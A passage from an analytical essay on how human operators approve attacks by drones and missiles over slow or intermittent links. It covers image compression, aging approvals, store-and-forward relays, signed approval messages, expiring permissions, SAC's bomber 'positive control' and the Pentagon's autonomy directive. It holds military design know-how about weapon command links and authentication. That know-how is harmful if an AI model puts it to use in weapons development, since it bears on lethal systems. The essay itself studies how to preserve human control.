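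Scharre's range, at one to two bits per pixel, spans the point where performance began to fall. Agin and colleagues recommended about two. Modern formats preserve more detail per bit, which supports Scharre's range. But single vehicles needed 18.3 lines to be recognised, compared with 7 for groups, and vehicles facing partly towards the camera needed 16.7, compared with 9.1 for vehicles seen from the side. The 13 pixels in the example would often have been too few for a lone vehicle at an angle.

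The test was also easier than a commander's decision, because the operators knew that every vehicle would be one of five military types, which the experimenters had shown them beforehand. Nobody had to tell an army truck from a farmer's. The results support Scharre on naming a military vehicle from a short list, but the test did not show whether an operator would notice that the software had nominated a civilian vehicle.

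Agin and colleagues also tested six operators with a view only 58 feet (18 metres) wide. The operators found every vehicle at the first step, with 3 lines across the vehicle, and needed fewer lines to recognise it because there was almost nothing else to search. A designer who wanted the best recognition scores for the fewest bytes would therefore crop the picture tightly around the target, which would also cut bystanders out of the picture.

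Frame rate matters less than spatial compression for naming a vehicle. In *Bandwidth Compression*, Swistak (1979) showed military targets at five frame rates to 48 observers, split into four groups that each saw a different level of spatial compression. Spatial compression had a significant effect on detection and recognition, and frame rate did not. That result suggests a single still is a sensible choice for identification. Frame rate does matter for other tasks. In *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, Swartz, Wallace and colleagues tested detection, recognition and tracking on video from real missions, and found that frame rate influenced some measures more and resolution others. In a second experiment by Agin and colleagues, operators who had to point the camera while searching a large area needed about two frames a second.

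### Plausible detail that was never there

Newer compression methods use neural networks, and some reach much lower data rates than JPEG with pictures that still look sharp. One network reduces the picture to a short code, and another at the receiving end generates a picture that fits the code. Engineers train the pair to produce pictures that are close to the originals and look realistic. The more weight they give to realism, the more freedom the second network has to fill gaps with plausible but false detail.

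Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, call a compression error a miscompression if it would change how a person describes that part of the picture. They inspected 552 pictures by eye after compression with five neural methods, and found miscompressions with all five. In one picture, a row of digits changed from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The new digits were clearly legible, and Google's text-recognition software read them as the wrong number too. In other pictures, a car's brake lights went out, arrows on traffic lights became round lights, and people in a park disappeared. JPEG compression of the picture with the digits to the same file size left them hard to read and obviously damaged, giving a viewer reason not to trust them.

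The park picture used 0.17 bits per pixel. At that rate a 320 by 240 snapshot is 1.6 kilobytes and takes about three seconds to send at 4 kilobits per second, instead of 20, which would appeal to anyone designing a weapon for a low-bandwidth link. But Hofer and Böhme found that the errors typically occurred in small details, and that pictures of a single large object against a flat background were less prone to them. The standing person in the earlier example takes up only about 27 of the 76,800 pixels. After this kind of compression, a tank in a desert would probably still be shown correctly, but the people beside it might not be.

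Hofer and Böhme didn't measure how often these errors occur, and they describe their work as exploratory, so the risk for a particular military system is unknown. They propose collecting a larger set of labelled errors, which could be used to train software to detect them. A drone still has the original picture, so it could decode the compressed one before sending it, compare the result with the original and send any area that differed too much as an ordinary JPEG.

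### What one frame leaves out

Even a perfect still image shows only one moment. Scharre describes lying on a mountain in Afghanistan in 2004 with a sniper team when a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. They heard chirping they took for her whistling to the goats, and later realised it came from a radio. She was reporting their position to Taliban fighters, who arrived soon after she left. The soldiers worked this out from her route, her glances, the sound and what happened next, but a still would have shown only a child and two goats.

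In that case a still would have made a person who was helping the enemy look harmless, and the opposite mistake is just as easy. A man with a long object on his shoulder could be a fighter or a farmer, and an operator might only be able to tell by watching where he goes and what he does with it. A picture of a house doesn't show who went in during the previous hour. Surrender is often a sequence in which people stop, put down their weapons and come out. A single frame might catch raised arms, but an arm about 10 centimetres thick is only half a pixel wide at the scale of the example.

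People also move after the drone takes the picture. In the opening example, 97 seconds pass between the snapshot and the impact. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 145 metres in that time, but the picture reaches only 29 metres to either side of the vehicle. To show everyone who could walk up to the vehicle before the impact, the picture would have to cover 290 metres by 290 metres. At the same scale, that would take about 34 times as many pixels, and each person would still be only 2.8 pixels wide.

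A drone can send some of the missing information with little data. Speed and direction take a few bytes, and two small images taken ten seconds apart show whether a person is walking or lying still. The drone could even send a short message that three people entered the building at 14:02, but the software would have to recognise the people, count them and determine that they went inside, and the operator couldn't check any of it.

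The doubt raised in Defense One is therefore weakest for a large military object far from anyone else, such as a warship at sea or a missile launcher in an empty desert, because there the commander mainly needs to identify the target. In a village or on a busy road, the decision depends on who is nearby and what they are doing, and a 10-kilobyte still shows very little of either.

### A label in place of a picture

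On the lowest-bandwidth links, a weapon might send only its classification of the target, such as "SA-12, 90 per cent", and no picture. A code for the type, a confidence figure, a position and a time would fit into about 20 bytes, one five-hundredth the size of a 10-kilobyte snapshot. The operator would then see the classification but none of the evidence for it.

Suppose the software nominates 100 targets and its 90 per cent figure is accurate. An operator who sees only the labels and has no other information can't tell the ten wrong nominations from the rest, and so can't improve on the 10 per cent error rate. Approving all 100 means ten attacks on the wrong target. Now suppose the operator also gets pictures, and uses them to reject seven of the ten wrong nominations but mistakenly rejects nine of the 90 right ones as well. That leaves 84 attacks, three of them on the wrong target, so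 the error rate falls from 10 per cent to under 4. These rejection rates are invented, and real operators may do better or worse.

An operator who insists on a higher confidence, say 95 per cent, adds delay but no judgment, because engineers could build the same threshold into the weapon before launch. The confidence figure is also least reliable where a check would help most. Software usually estimates its confidence from the examples its makers trained and tested it on, and an enemy who builds decoys tries to make objects unlike those examples.

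A person can still use a bare label if they can check it against other evidence. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system alerted the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov to one American missile launch and then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Scharre recounts that Petrov found it odd that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He asked the ground radar operators, who had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, although he put the odds of a real attack at about even. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm.

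Petrov had a second set of sensors, a general idea of what a real attack would look like, and a few minutes to use them. An operator who receives "SA-12, 90 per cent" over a thin link may know that friendly troops are in the area, or that a satellite photographed the site that morning and found it empty. Without such knowledge, the operator can only accept or reject the classification without checking it.

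## Approvals given in advance or delivered late

A commander with a working link can answer a nomination within a minute or so. If the weapon loses contact for half an hour at a time, the system can store the nomination and the answer and send each when a connection opens, which engineers call store-and-forward. Alternatively, a person can approve the target before contact ends, and the weapon can keep that approval until it strikes. Either way, the weapon attacks some time after the person judged the scene, and the delay can be far longer than the 97 seconds in the opening example.

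### A question and an answer that wait for a relay

Suppose the drone over the road can reach headquarters only through a relay aircraft, which takes 15 minutes to fly from one to the other. On each visit the relay is in range for 60 seconds and exchanges data at 4 kilobits per second.

1. At 14:00 the drone photographs a parked missile launcher and stores a 10-kilobyte snapshot.
2. At 14:10 the relay passes the drone and collects the snapshot, which takes 20 seconds.
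3. At 14:25 the relay reaches headquarters and delivers the snapshot.
4. At 14:27 an officer approves the attack, but the relay has already left.
5. At 14:55 the relay returns to headquarters and collects the approval.
6. At 15:10 the relay reaches the drone, which now has permission to attack.

By then the approval is 43 minutes old and the picture is 70 minutes old. If the officer had answered in the 40 seconds or so before the relay left, the drone would have had permission at 14:40, so this schedule gives the officer a reason to answer hastily. Once the relay has gone, any answer before 14:55 arrives at the same time. The officer can use that half-hour to consult a lawyer or compare the site with other intelligence, which a commander on a live link may not have time to do. But the officer is still judging a picture that will be more than an hour old when the drone can act.

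### How delay-tolerant networks store and delete messages

Most internet connections fail if the sender and the receiver are not reachable at the same time. In a delay-tolerant network, each device on the route keeps a message until it can connect to the next device. Burleigh, Fall and Birrane define the standard for such networks in *Bundle Protocol Version 7* (RFC 9171). They did not write it for weapons, but an approval sent this way would need most of the same mechanisms.

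The protocol packs each message into a "bundle" with everything the receiver needs to use it, because getting an answer to a question might take hours. The header lists the sender, destination, creation time and lifetime, and no device may change it in transit. If a contact is too short to send the whole bundle, a device can split it. A relay that was in range of the drone for only 12 seconds would collect 6 of the snapshot's 10 kilobytes and fetch the rest on its next visit. The officer would not see the snapshot until headquarters had both parts.

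A bundle's lifetime is the period after its creation during which the message is useful. When a bundle's age exceeds its lifetime, any device holding it must delete it. Devices without an accurate clock can work out the age because each device on the route adds the time it held the bundle to a running total.

If the officer issues the approval at 14:27 with a lifetime of 30 minutes, it expires at 14:57, two minutes after the relay has collected it. The relay deletes it, and the drone holds fire. That outcome is safe, but the officer doesn't learn that the approval expired, and the drone can't distinguish an expired approval from a lost refusal or from an officer who never saw the picture. The protocol includes status reports, but devices leave them off by default because one bundle crossing four devices could generate seven. Even a delivery report would confirm only that the approval had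 reached the weapon's software, not that the weapon had acted on it.

With a lifetime of 45 minutes, the approval would arrive two minutes before it expired. But the lifetime runs from the officer's approval, so it ignores the 27 minutes that had already passed since the drone took the picture. It also has no effect after delivery, because the protocol removes old messages from the network but does not control what a receiver does with a message it already has. The weapon therefore needs its own time limit on the approval, counted from the time of the picture.

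Withdrawing an approval takes as long as sending one. If headquarters learns at 15:12 that friendly troops have reached the site, the relay can collect the cancellation at 15:25 and deliver it at 15:40, half an hour after the drone received permission to attack.

Apparently, no fielded weapon is publicly known to receive its approvals by store-and-forward. The CERBERUS robots came close, because they stored their reports until they regained contact, but the supervisor sent decisions to the judges and did not need to send them back to the robots.

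Few targets suit the method, which may be why nobody seems to have fielded it. A moving target will usually have left before the answer arrives. Planners can approve a fixed, known target before launch, as they do for an ordinary cruise missile. That leaves targets that the weapon discovers in flight and that stay put for an hour or more, such as a parked launcher or a new supply depot.

### Choosing the target just before the link fails

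The most common form of advance approval is given only seconds before the attack. An operator flies a drone by live video and selects a target, and the software locks on, following that object in the camera image. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone finishes the attack. 24 Канал reported in 2026 that some Ukrainian drones work this way. Horowitz (2025) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the war had shown the need for weapons with onboard AI, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

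If the operator locks on from 500 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the approval is 20 seconds old at impact. Until the link drops, the operator has live video, which shows what people are doing as well as what the target is. A vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in those 20 seconds, but the camera follows it. The main problem is that nobody can call off the attack if a child runs into the road, or notice that the software has switched to another vehicle that passed in front of the first.

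If the operator locked on from 20 kilometres away, the drone would fly without supervision for more than 13 minutes. The operator has also decided much less if the drone stores only a location, as with the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost links

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, restricted semi-autonomous weapons carried by or integrated with unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not allowed to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore finish its attack on a vehicle that the operator had locked onto, or fly on to a depot chosen before launch, but it could not attack a launcher that it discovered after the link went down.

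The department reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), so the rule stood for just over ten years. The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, comments on the changes he considered most significant and does not mention the omission.

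Much of the rule remains in the definitions, but engineers now have to infer the required behaviour after link loss, which used to be an explicit design requirement. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would therefore have an autonomous mode. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fell under one of a few exemptions, mostly for defensive systems. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

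The 2023 text is clearer about what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank does not count as one. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the document. Under this distinction, a stored approval to attack a particular column on the northern road selects a target group, but a stored approval to attack any tank of a given type within a set area does not.

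Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, defends some wider approvals. He imagines a commander sending future drone aircraft into a war zone to attack enemy bombers, with the drones launching missiles once they identify one. In his view the commander supplies the human judgment by authorising the mission, and remains accountable for it. He adds that such weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. The commander in his example has judged the war, the area and the type of target, but has not seen any of the aircraft the drones will shoot down.

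Horowitz also points out that the directive does not regulate experiments. At Yuma in 2018, DARPA could therefore let CODE's aircraft engage unexpected targets without a link. The lost-link rule then in force would have barred a fielded semi-autonomous drone from doing the same.

A newer text may have replaced the 2023 directive, because the deadline for updating it was 3 September 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a rapid update could pose to US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce those risks if the new text limited commanders' and operators' ability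 to exercise judgment.

### How an approval ages

An approval goes out of date because the target moves and because the scene around it changes. If a vehicle travels at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt, and the area of that circle is:

A = π(vt)²

After ten minutes, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples this area. If the vehicle is on a single road with no turnings, it must be somewhere on a 13-kilometre stretch.

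For the surroundings, suppose civilians enter the scene at random, on average once every T minutes. The chance that at least one has entered since the picture is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

With T at 20 minutes and a ten-minute-old approval, this is 1 minus e to the power of minus 0.5, or 39 per cent.

| Age of the approval | Distance a vehicle can cover at 40 km/h | Area it could be in | Chance that a civilian has entered |
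|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 22% |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 78% |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 95% |

The two formulas matter for different targets. The parked launcher in the relay example has not moved, so its position is still good after 70 minutes, but the chance that somebody has entered the scene is 97 per cent. A warship at sea has few civilians nearby, but it moves constantly. For the drone that locks on 20 seconds before impact, the camera tracks the target's movement, and the chance that somebody has entered the scene is less than 2 per cent.

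The civilian figures are too high if visitors soon leave. If each stays for five minutes on average, the chance that somebody is present after ten minutes is 19 per cent instead of 39, and it never rises above about 22 per cent however old the approval gets. An operator would learn more there from how busy the place usually is than from the age of the picture. The figures are too low where people arrive on a schedule. A school may be empty at 7:50 and full at 8:00, and an operator could not predict that from an average arrival rate.

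The same formulas can set a time limit on an approval. If a commander will accept a 5 per cent chance that a civilian has entered, the approval should expire after about one minute where people arrive every 20 minutes, and after 74 minutes where they arrive once a day. For a moving target, the limit is the time the target needs to leave the area that the weapon can search. If the drone's camera covers a radius of one kilometre, a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour can leave that area in 90 seconds, and a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour can leave it in 12 minutes.

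A drone can also check the target area again before it strikes. The operator could approve an attack on the condition that nobody is within 50 metres of the launcher, and the drone would check this with its own camera, which isn't limited by the link's bandwidth. This would catch many of the changes in the second formula, but the software would make the newest and most important observation, and the operator would have no picture with which to check it.

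### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), in service from 1982 to 1994, had this problem. It could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so another source, such as a helicopter or patrol aircraft, had to report the enemy ship's position. The missile had no data link to receive an update. If the target had moved by the time the missile arrived, the missile flew a search pattern to find it.

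Suppose the target is 450 kilometres away and can sail at 30 knots, or 56 kilometres an hour. At the Tomahawk's top speed of 885 kilometres an hour, the flight takes about 30 minutes, and the ship can be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres. If the position report was already an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 22,000 square kilometres. With one merchant ship for every 2,500 square kilometres, the smaller circle holds one and the larger about nine. A missile that attacked the first ship it met would choose the right one half the time in the smaller circle and about one time in ten in the larger.

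Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it could not reliably distinguish warships from merchant ships. McGrath thought the Navy might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet fleet, but that officers were unlikely to get permission to fire in a lesser conflict. He called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also worried that if there was no enemy ship in the search area, the Navy would waste an expensive missile that it might need the next day.

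This explains why officers were reluctant to use the TASM, but it is only one officer's recollection and not the Navy's stated reason for retiring it. The timing suggests that the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 also contributed, because it removed the one enemy against whom McGrath thought the risk to merchant ships might be acceptable. If commanders would use the missile only in a world war, the Navy had less reason to keep it once that war seemed unlikely.

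When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over more autonomy, because updates on the target in flight would make officers far more willing to fire. A reusable drone that found no target could fly home instead of being wasted, but it would still pose a risk to merchant ships.

The Navy's newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has a range of up to 500 nautical miles (about 930 kilometres) and does have a data link. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it can use rough position data to find a "predefined target" among many ships when communications fail. If so, the stored approval covers one particular ship rather than any ship in the area, which would fix the TASM's main fault. But the public evidence is thin. Scharre notes that Lockheed used to advertise the missile as "autonomous" and changed this to "semiautonomous" in several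 places after a newspaper article in 2014.

### What a stored approval has to contain

An approval that will travel through relays or wait in a weapon has to include its own limits, because the person who gave it may not be reachable when the weapon uses it. It should identify the target, the place, the time limit, the approver and the evidence the approver saw. It also needs proof that it is genuine and is not an old message that someone recorded and sent again. The table shows one way to fit this into a short message.

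| Field | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination number | Says which proposal the officer approved | 4 bytes |
| Type of target | Stops the approval from covering a different object | 2 bytes |
| Position and radius | Limits the attack to a place | 10 bytes |
| Fingerprint of the snapshot | Ties the approval to the picture the officer saw | 32 bytes |
| Time of the snapshot and expiry | Sets the time limit | 8 bytes |
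| Officer and weapon | Names who approved and which weapon may act | 8 bytes |
| Counter | Exposes a repeated message | 4 bytes |
| Digital signature | Proves who sent the message and that nobody has altered it | 64 bytes |

The approval totals 132 bytes and takes about a quarter of a second to send at 4 kilobits per second, compared with 20 seconds for the snapshot.

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the snapshot, and changing any pixel produces a different code. Before attacking, the drone computes the fingerprint of the snapshot it sent and compares it with the one in the approval. If an enemy had replaced the picture on its way to headquarters, so that the officer approved an attack on something else, the codes would differ and the drone would reject the approval.

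A signature doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine approval and sending it again later, because the copy's signature is still valid. The usual defence is to number the messages and have the weapon reject any number it has already received. Messages can arrive out of order in a store-and-forward network, so a weapon that accepted only rising numbers would reject some valid approvals. It has to keep a list of used numbers instead, and it can delete each one when the approval expires. Burleigh and colleagues note that several copies of a bundle may exist in the network at once, so the list also protects against accidental repeats. Their protocol leaves signatures to a separate security standard, and they advise any device that receives a bundle to check that it is authentic before doing anything with it.

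Engineers can choose between several kinds of proof, and on the slowest links the size matters:

| Proof | Size | At 100 bits per second | At 2.4 kilobits per second | At 4 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code made with a shared secret key | 16 bytes | 1.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Ed25519, a common digital signature | 64 bytes | 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
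| ML-DSA-44, a signature designed to resist quantum computers | 2,420 bytes | 3 minutes 14 seconds | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |

The shared-key code is the shortest, but the weapon has to carry the same secret key as headquarters. An enemy who captured the weapon and extracted the key could forge approvals for every other weapon that used it. With a digital signature, headquarters keeps the signing key, and the weapon carries only a public key that can check signatures but not make them. The signature also shows which officer's key produced the approval, although it can't show that the officer looked at the picture.

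Even the largest signature adds only seconds on a radio link of a few kilobits per second, but it takes over three minutes on an acoustic link of 100 bits per second, such as one to a submerged weapon. A designer could avoid this delay by generating a list of random 16-byte codes before launch, one for each future nomination. The weapon would store only a fingerprint of each code, so capturing the weapon would not reveal the codes. To approve nomination 17, the officer would send code 17 and the number, 20 bytes in all, which takes 1.6 seconds at 100 bits per second. But this message no longer carries a fingerprint of the picture, so headquarters would need another way to make sure that the picture on the officer's screen came from the weapon.

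## Scheduled check-ins and authority that runs out

Each approval in the relay example covered a single target, and withdrawing one took about half an hour. For a weapon on a long patrol, a commander can instead grant a general permission that expires after a short time, and keep renewing it. The weapon reports at set times, and the commander answers each report by renewing, changing or withdrawing the permission. If no valid answer arrives before the permission expires, the weapon stops attacking.

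Suppose a drone has permission to attack missile launchers along a stretch of road. It makes contact every five minutes, and each successful contact resets the time left on its permission to 15 minutes.

1. At 14:00 the drone reports its position, its fuel and anything it has found, and the commander renews the permission until 14:15.
2. At 14:02 the commander learns that friendly troops are about to use the road and decides to withdraw the permission.
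3. At 14:05 and 14:10 jamming blocks the contact, so the withdrawal doesn't reach the drone.
4. At 14:15 the third contact fails and the permission lapses. The drone stops attacking and does whatever its planners chose for this case, such as circling or flying home.

For 13 minutes the drone could have attacked against the commander's wishes. But from 14:15 the commander knows, even without hearing from the drone, that its authority has expired, and can send the troops forward. That holds only if the drone doesn't start any attack it can't finish by 14:15. If it needs a minute to fly in and starts at 14:14:50, it will strike at 14:15:50.

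Here the commander renews a mission, so the drone may attack a launcher it finds at 14:06 even though nobody has seen a picture of it. A commander who wants to judge each target has to combine the check-ins with approval of snapshots. The expiry then limits how long the drone can use approvals it already holds.

### Leases and dead-man's switches

Computer engineers call this arrangement a lease. A server lets a device use something for a fixed time, and the device has to ask for more time before the lease ends. Home routers lease network addresses to phones this way. If a phone breaks or leaves the house, the router waits for the lease to run out and gives the address to another device, without having to find the phone. Phones normally ask for a renewal halfway through the lease, which leaves time to try again if the first request fails. The drone's 15-minute permission similarly gives it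 three chances to renew.

The weapon should time its authority from when it sent its last report, rather than from when it received the commander's renewal. Suppose a drone sends a report at 14:00 and the commander replies with a 15-minute renewal. An enemy jams the drone's receiver, records the renewal and plays it to the drone at 14:09. The signature is genuine and the drone has never seen the message number before, so checks for forged or repeated messages don't catch the delay. If the drone counts from when it receives the renewal, it keeps its authority until 14:24. If it instead numbers each report, accepts only a renewal that quotes that number, and counts from when it sent the report, its authority ends at 14:15 however long the enemy holds the renewal back. This method also doesn't need the drone and headquarters to agree on the time of day.

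A dead-man's switch depends on a person's continued action rather than on a message. A train driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. An unconscious driver's weight can keep the pedal down, so on many trains the driver must also press a button every so often.

Check-ins have a similar weakness, because headquarters could run software that renews every permission automatically as long as the link works. Those renewals would show that the radio works, but not that anyone had read the drone's report. Automatic renewal becomes more tempting as the number of weapons grows. An operator with 12 drones that each check in every five minutes must decide on 144 renewals an hour, or one every 25 seconds.

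### Bombers that turned back without an order

The best-known use of the idea involved nuclear bombers. In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground. It therefore aimed to keep a third of them on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. SAC still had to decide when to launch them, and a radar warning might be false.

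The U.S. Air Force's top-secret 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a procedure the Air Force called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". Before take-off, planners briefed each crew on a point along its route. If the crew had not received the "go" word by that point, it turned round and flew home. On 1 March 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff instructed the commander of Strategic Air Command to launch the alert force automatically under this procedure in a defence emergency.

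Bombers that heard nothing were to turn back, because attacking after a false alarm would have been far worse than missing a real order. The Air Force reported that the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in its tests. Suppose 100 bombers take off. If the alarm is false, all 100 come home, even if every radio fails. If the war is real and the president orders the attack, about five miss the order and turn back. If the rule had been to attack unless recalled, then at the same rate about five bombers would have missed the recall after a false alarm and gone on to the Soviet Union.

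The 95 per cent figure comes from peacetime tests, when the transmitters were not under attack. SAC later kept a command post in the air, starting in February 1961 (Burr 2010). Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* describes it as a converted tanker, with a general on board, that could direct the bombers if an attack destroyed the ground stations.

The chief of staff also explained why missiles could not replace the bombers. Future warning radars would probably pick up false targets, and nobody could turn a missile back. Bombers could take off on weak evidence because they needed a second order to continue past the turning point. This safeguard made it acceptable to launch them automatically, with little human judgment at take-off. A commander may likewise launch drones earlier, and on weaker information, if their authority expires.

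### What the coded order could convey

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gives a contemporary account of the order. SAC had scores of emergency war plans, and the alert order named one of them. A crew needed a coded order such as "Implement Plan Red Fox Eight" to go past the turning point. The crew then had to check the order with its base, examine the message and frequency for signs of an enemy decoy, and receive a further confirmation.

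Seven bits are enough to pick one of 128 plans, and the rest of the message only had to show that it was genuine. The plan already contained everything else the crew needed, including the route and the targets. The order could tell the crew to carry out the plan but could not add to it or correct it, and it gave no reasons and no news of what had changed since take-off. The president judged whether the country was at war and which plan to use, but planners had chosen the individual targets long before.

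During SAC's first trial of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, from September to December 1958, headquarters sent the crews frequent routine messages that required no answer. Burr describes these "Foxtrot" messages and a separate version that would have committed a crew to combat. Regular messages let a crew know that the radio is working even when there are no orders. Keeping the two kinds of message separate also distinguishes permission to attack from the signal that the link works. Automatically renewing a drone's permission to attack would combine them.

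Positive control was stricter than a lease before the attack order and looser after it. A bomber crew had no permission to attack until the order came, whereas a drone on a lease has permission from the start and loses it later. Once the crew had the order, it needed no renewal, though Time reports that commanders could still recall the aircraft until they dropped their bombs. A crew that heard nothing more would therefore attack. If the president had reversed the order and the recall had reached only 95 of 100 bombers, the other five would have carried on.

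The crews also had to carry out the default themselves. Major Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whose memoir Burr quotes, wrote that "there was no such system" as the electronic lock shown in films of the period, which stopped a B-52's crew from arming its bombs without permission. He was amazed at the total reliance on the crews' integrity. On a drone, software enforces the expiry, so it doesn't depend on anybody's loyalty, but the drone also has no crew to notice that an order makes no sense.

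The Air Force's chief of staff wrote that the procedure would put bombers in the air "without the slightest risk" if an alert was false. That was too strong even apart from the missing lock, because positive control could prevent a mistaken attack but not a crash. Burr notes that the later programme of constant airborne alert ended after armed B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spreading radioactive debris.

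### Choosing how long a permission lasts

In the drone example, a commander who changes their mind just after a successful contact can face up to 15 minutes in which the drone still has authority. Suppose each contact succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The withdrawal then gets through as follows:

- at the first contact, after 5 minutes, with a probability of 70 per cent
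- at the second, after 10 minutes, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent
- at the third, after 15 minutes, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3 per cent

In the remaining 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), all three contacts fail and the permission lapses at 15 minutes. On average, the drone's authority ends about seven minutes after the commander changes their mind. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers about 10 kilometres in that time, and 22.5 kilometres in the full 15 minutes.

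A two-hour patrol has 24 contacts, and the chance of at least one run of three misses, which would cause an unwanted lapse, is 36 per cent. This is much higher than the 2.7 per cent chance of missing any particular three contacts in a row, because a run can begin at almost any contact. The table shows how the chance over a patrol changes with the number of missed contacts planners allow, and with heavier jamming that lets only 30 per cent of contacts through.

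| Missed contacts before permission lapses | Longest time without supervision | Chance of a lapse in two hours, 70% of contacts succeed | Chance of a lapse in two hours, 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 83% | over 99% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 36% | 99% |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 12% | 94% |
| 6 | 30 minutes | 1% | 62% |
| 12 | 60 minutes | under 0.1% | 6% |

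If the drone returns home when its permission lapses, a 10-minute limit will cut short most patrols, even on the better link. For nearly all patrols to survive heavy jamming, the commander has to accept an hour in which nobody can stop the drone. An hour-long permission also covers attacks on scenes that may have changed a great deal since the last report, so it can become outdated just as an approval can.

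Real jamming tends to come in long stretches, because a drone flies into a jammer's range and stays there. If a jammer covers 20 minutes of the route, any permission shorter than 20 minutes will expire, whatever the average success rate. The table's figures for the longer permissions on the better link are therefore too optimistic.

More frequent contacts ease the trade-off. If the drone tries every minute instead of every five, and still loses its permission after 15 minutes without a renewal, it has 15 chances to renew. With independent failures, the chance that all 15 fail is about one in 70 million, and a withdrawal gets through after about a minute and a half on average. But every report the drone transmits helps an enemy find it. The drone could avoid this by transmitting nothing and listening for renewals broadcast by headquarters, as SAC's crews did with the routine messages. The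 commander would then renew the permission without knowing what the drone had seen, whether it had already attacked, or whether it was still flying.

A renewal uses almost none of the link's capacity. A report number, an expiry time and a 16-byte proof that the message is genuine total 24 bytes, which take about a twentieth of a second to send at 4 kilobits per second. Over a two-hour patrol, 24 renewals use less than a seventeenth of the data in one 10-kilobyte snapshot. Their small size explains why check-ins are appealing on very low-bandwidth links, but the commander learns little from them unless the drone uses the rest of the window to send pictures.

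### What the Pentagon requires when limits fail

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require check-ins, but its rule for weapons that overrun their intended time comes close to an expiry of authority. The 2012 version required such weapons to end their engagements or "seek additional human operator input". The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints to the time limit. Scharre (2023) points out the new area limit and the softer opening words, which used to require testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" this behaviour and now require them to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

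The 2023 version also replaces "seek" with "obtain", which matters on a low-bandwidth link. A drone that requests input and gets no reply has sought input but not obtained it, so on a literal reading the newer text allows it only to end the engagement. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to tighten the rule.

The commander still chooses the limits. A permission of 24 hours over a whole province would satisfy the clause if the commander intended it, and the weapon would not have to contact anyone while it stayed inside those limits. The clause therefore ensures that a weapon's authority ends, but not that a person will review the situation before then. Using maps and time limits instead of approving each target raises separate legal and ethical questions.

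A weapon also needs a reliable estimate of its position to stay inside its area. Suppose jamming cuts off satellite navigation, and the error in a drone's estimate grows by 100 metres a minute. After ten minutes, the drone could be a kilometre from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside its area, it would have to stop attacking anything within a kilometre of the edge, and this strip would keep widening.

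The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the update to the directive, requires military AI to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either while a drone is out of contact, so by that definition the drone in the example is uncontrollable for up to 15 minutes at a time.

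Another clause may cause trouble for expiring permissions. It directs the agencies to make sure that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. If a weapon's renewals travel over a company's satellites, the company could end the weapon's authority by cutting off the service until the permission expires. An enemy could do the same by jamming the link. The military could protect the renewals by keeping the signing keys itself and using more than one network, but it can't fully remove the risk, because anyone who manages to block the renewals can still end the permission.

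### Getting permission back

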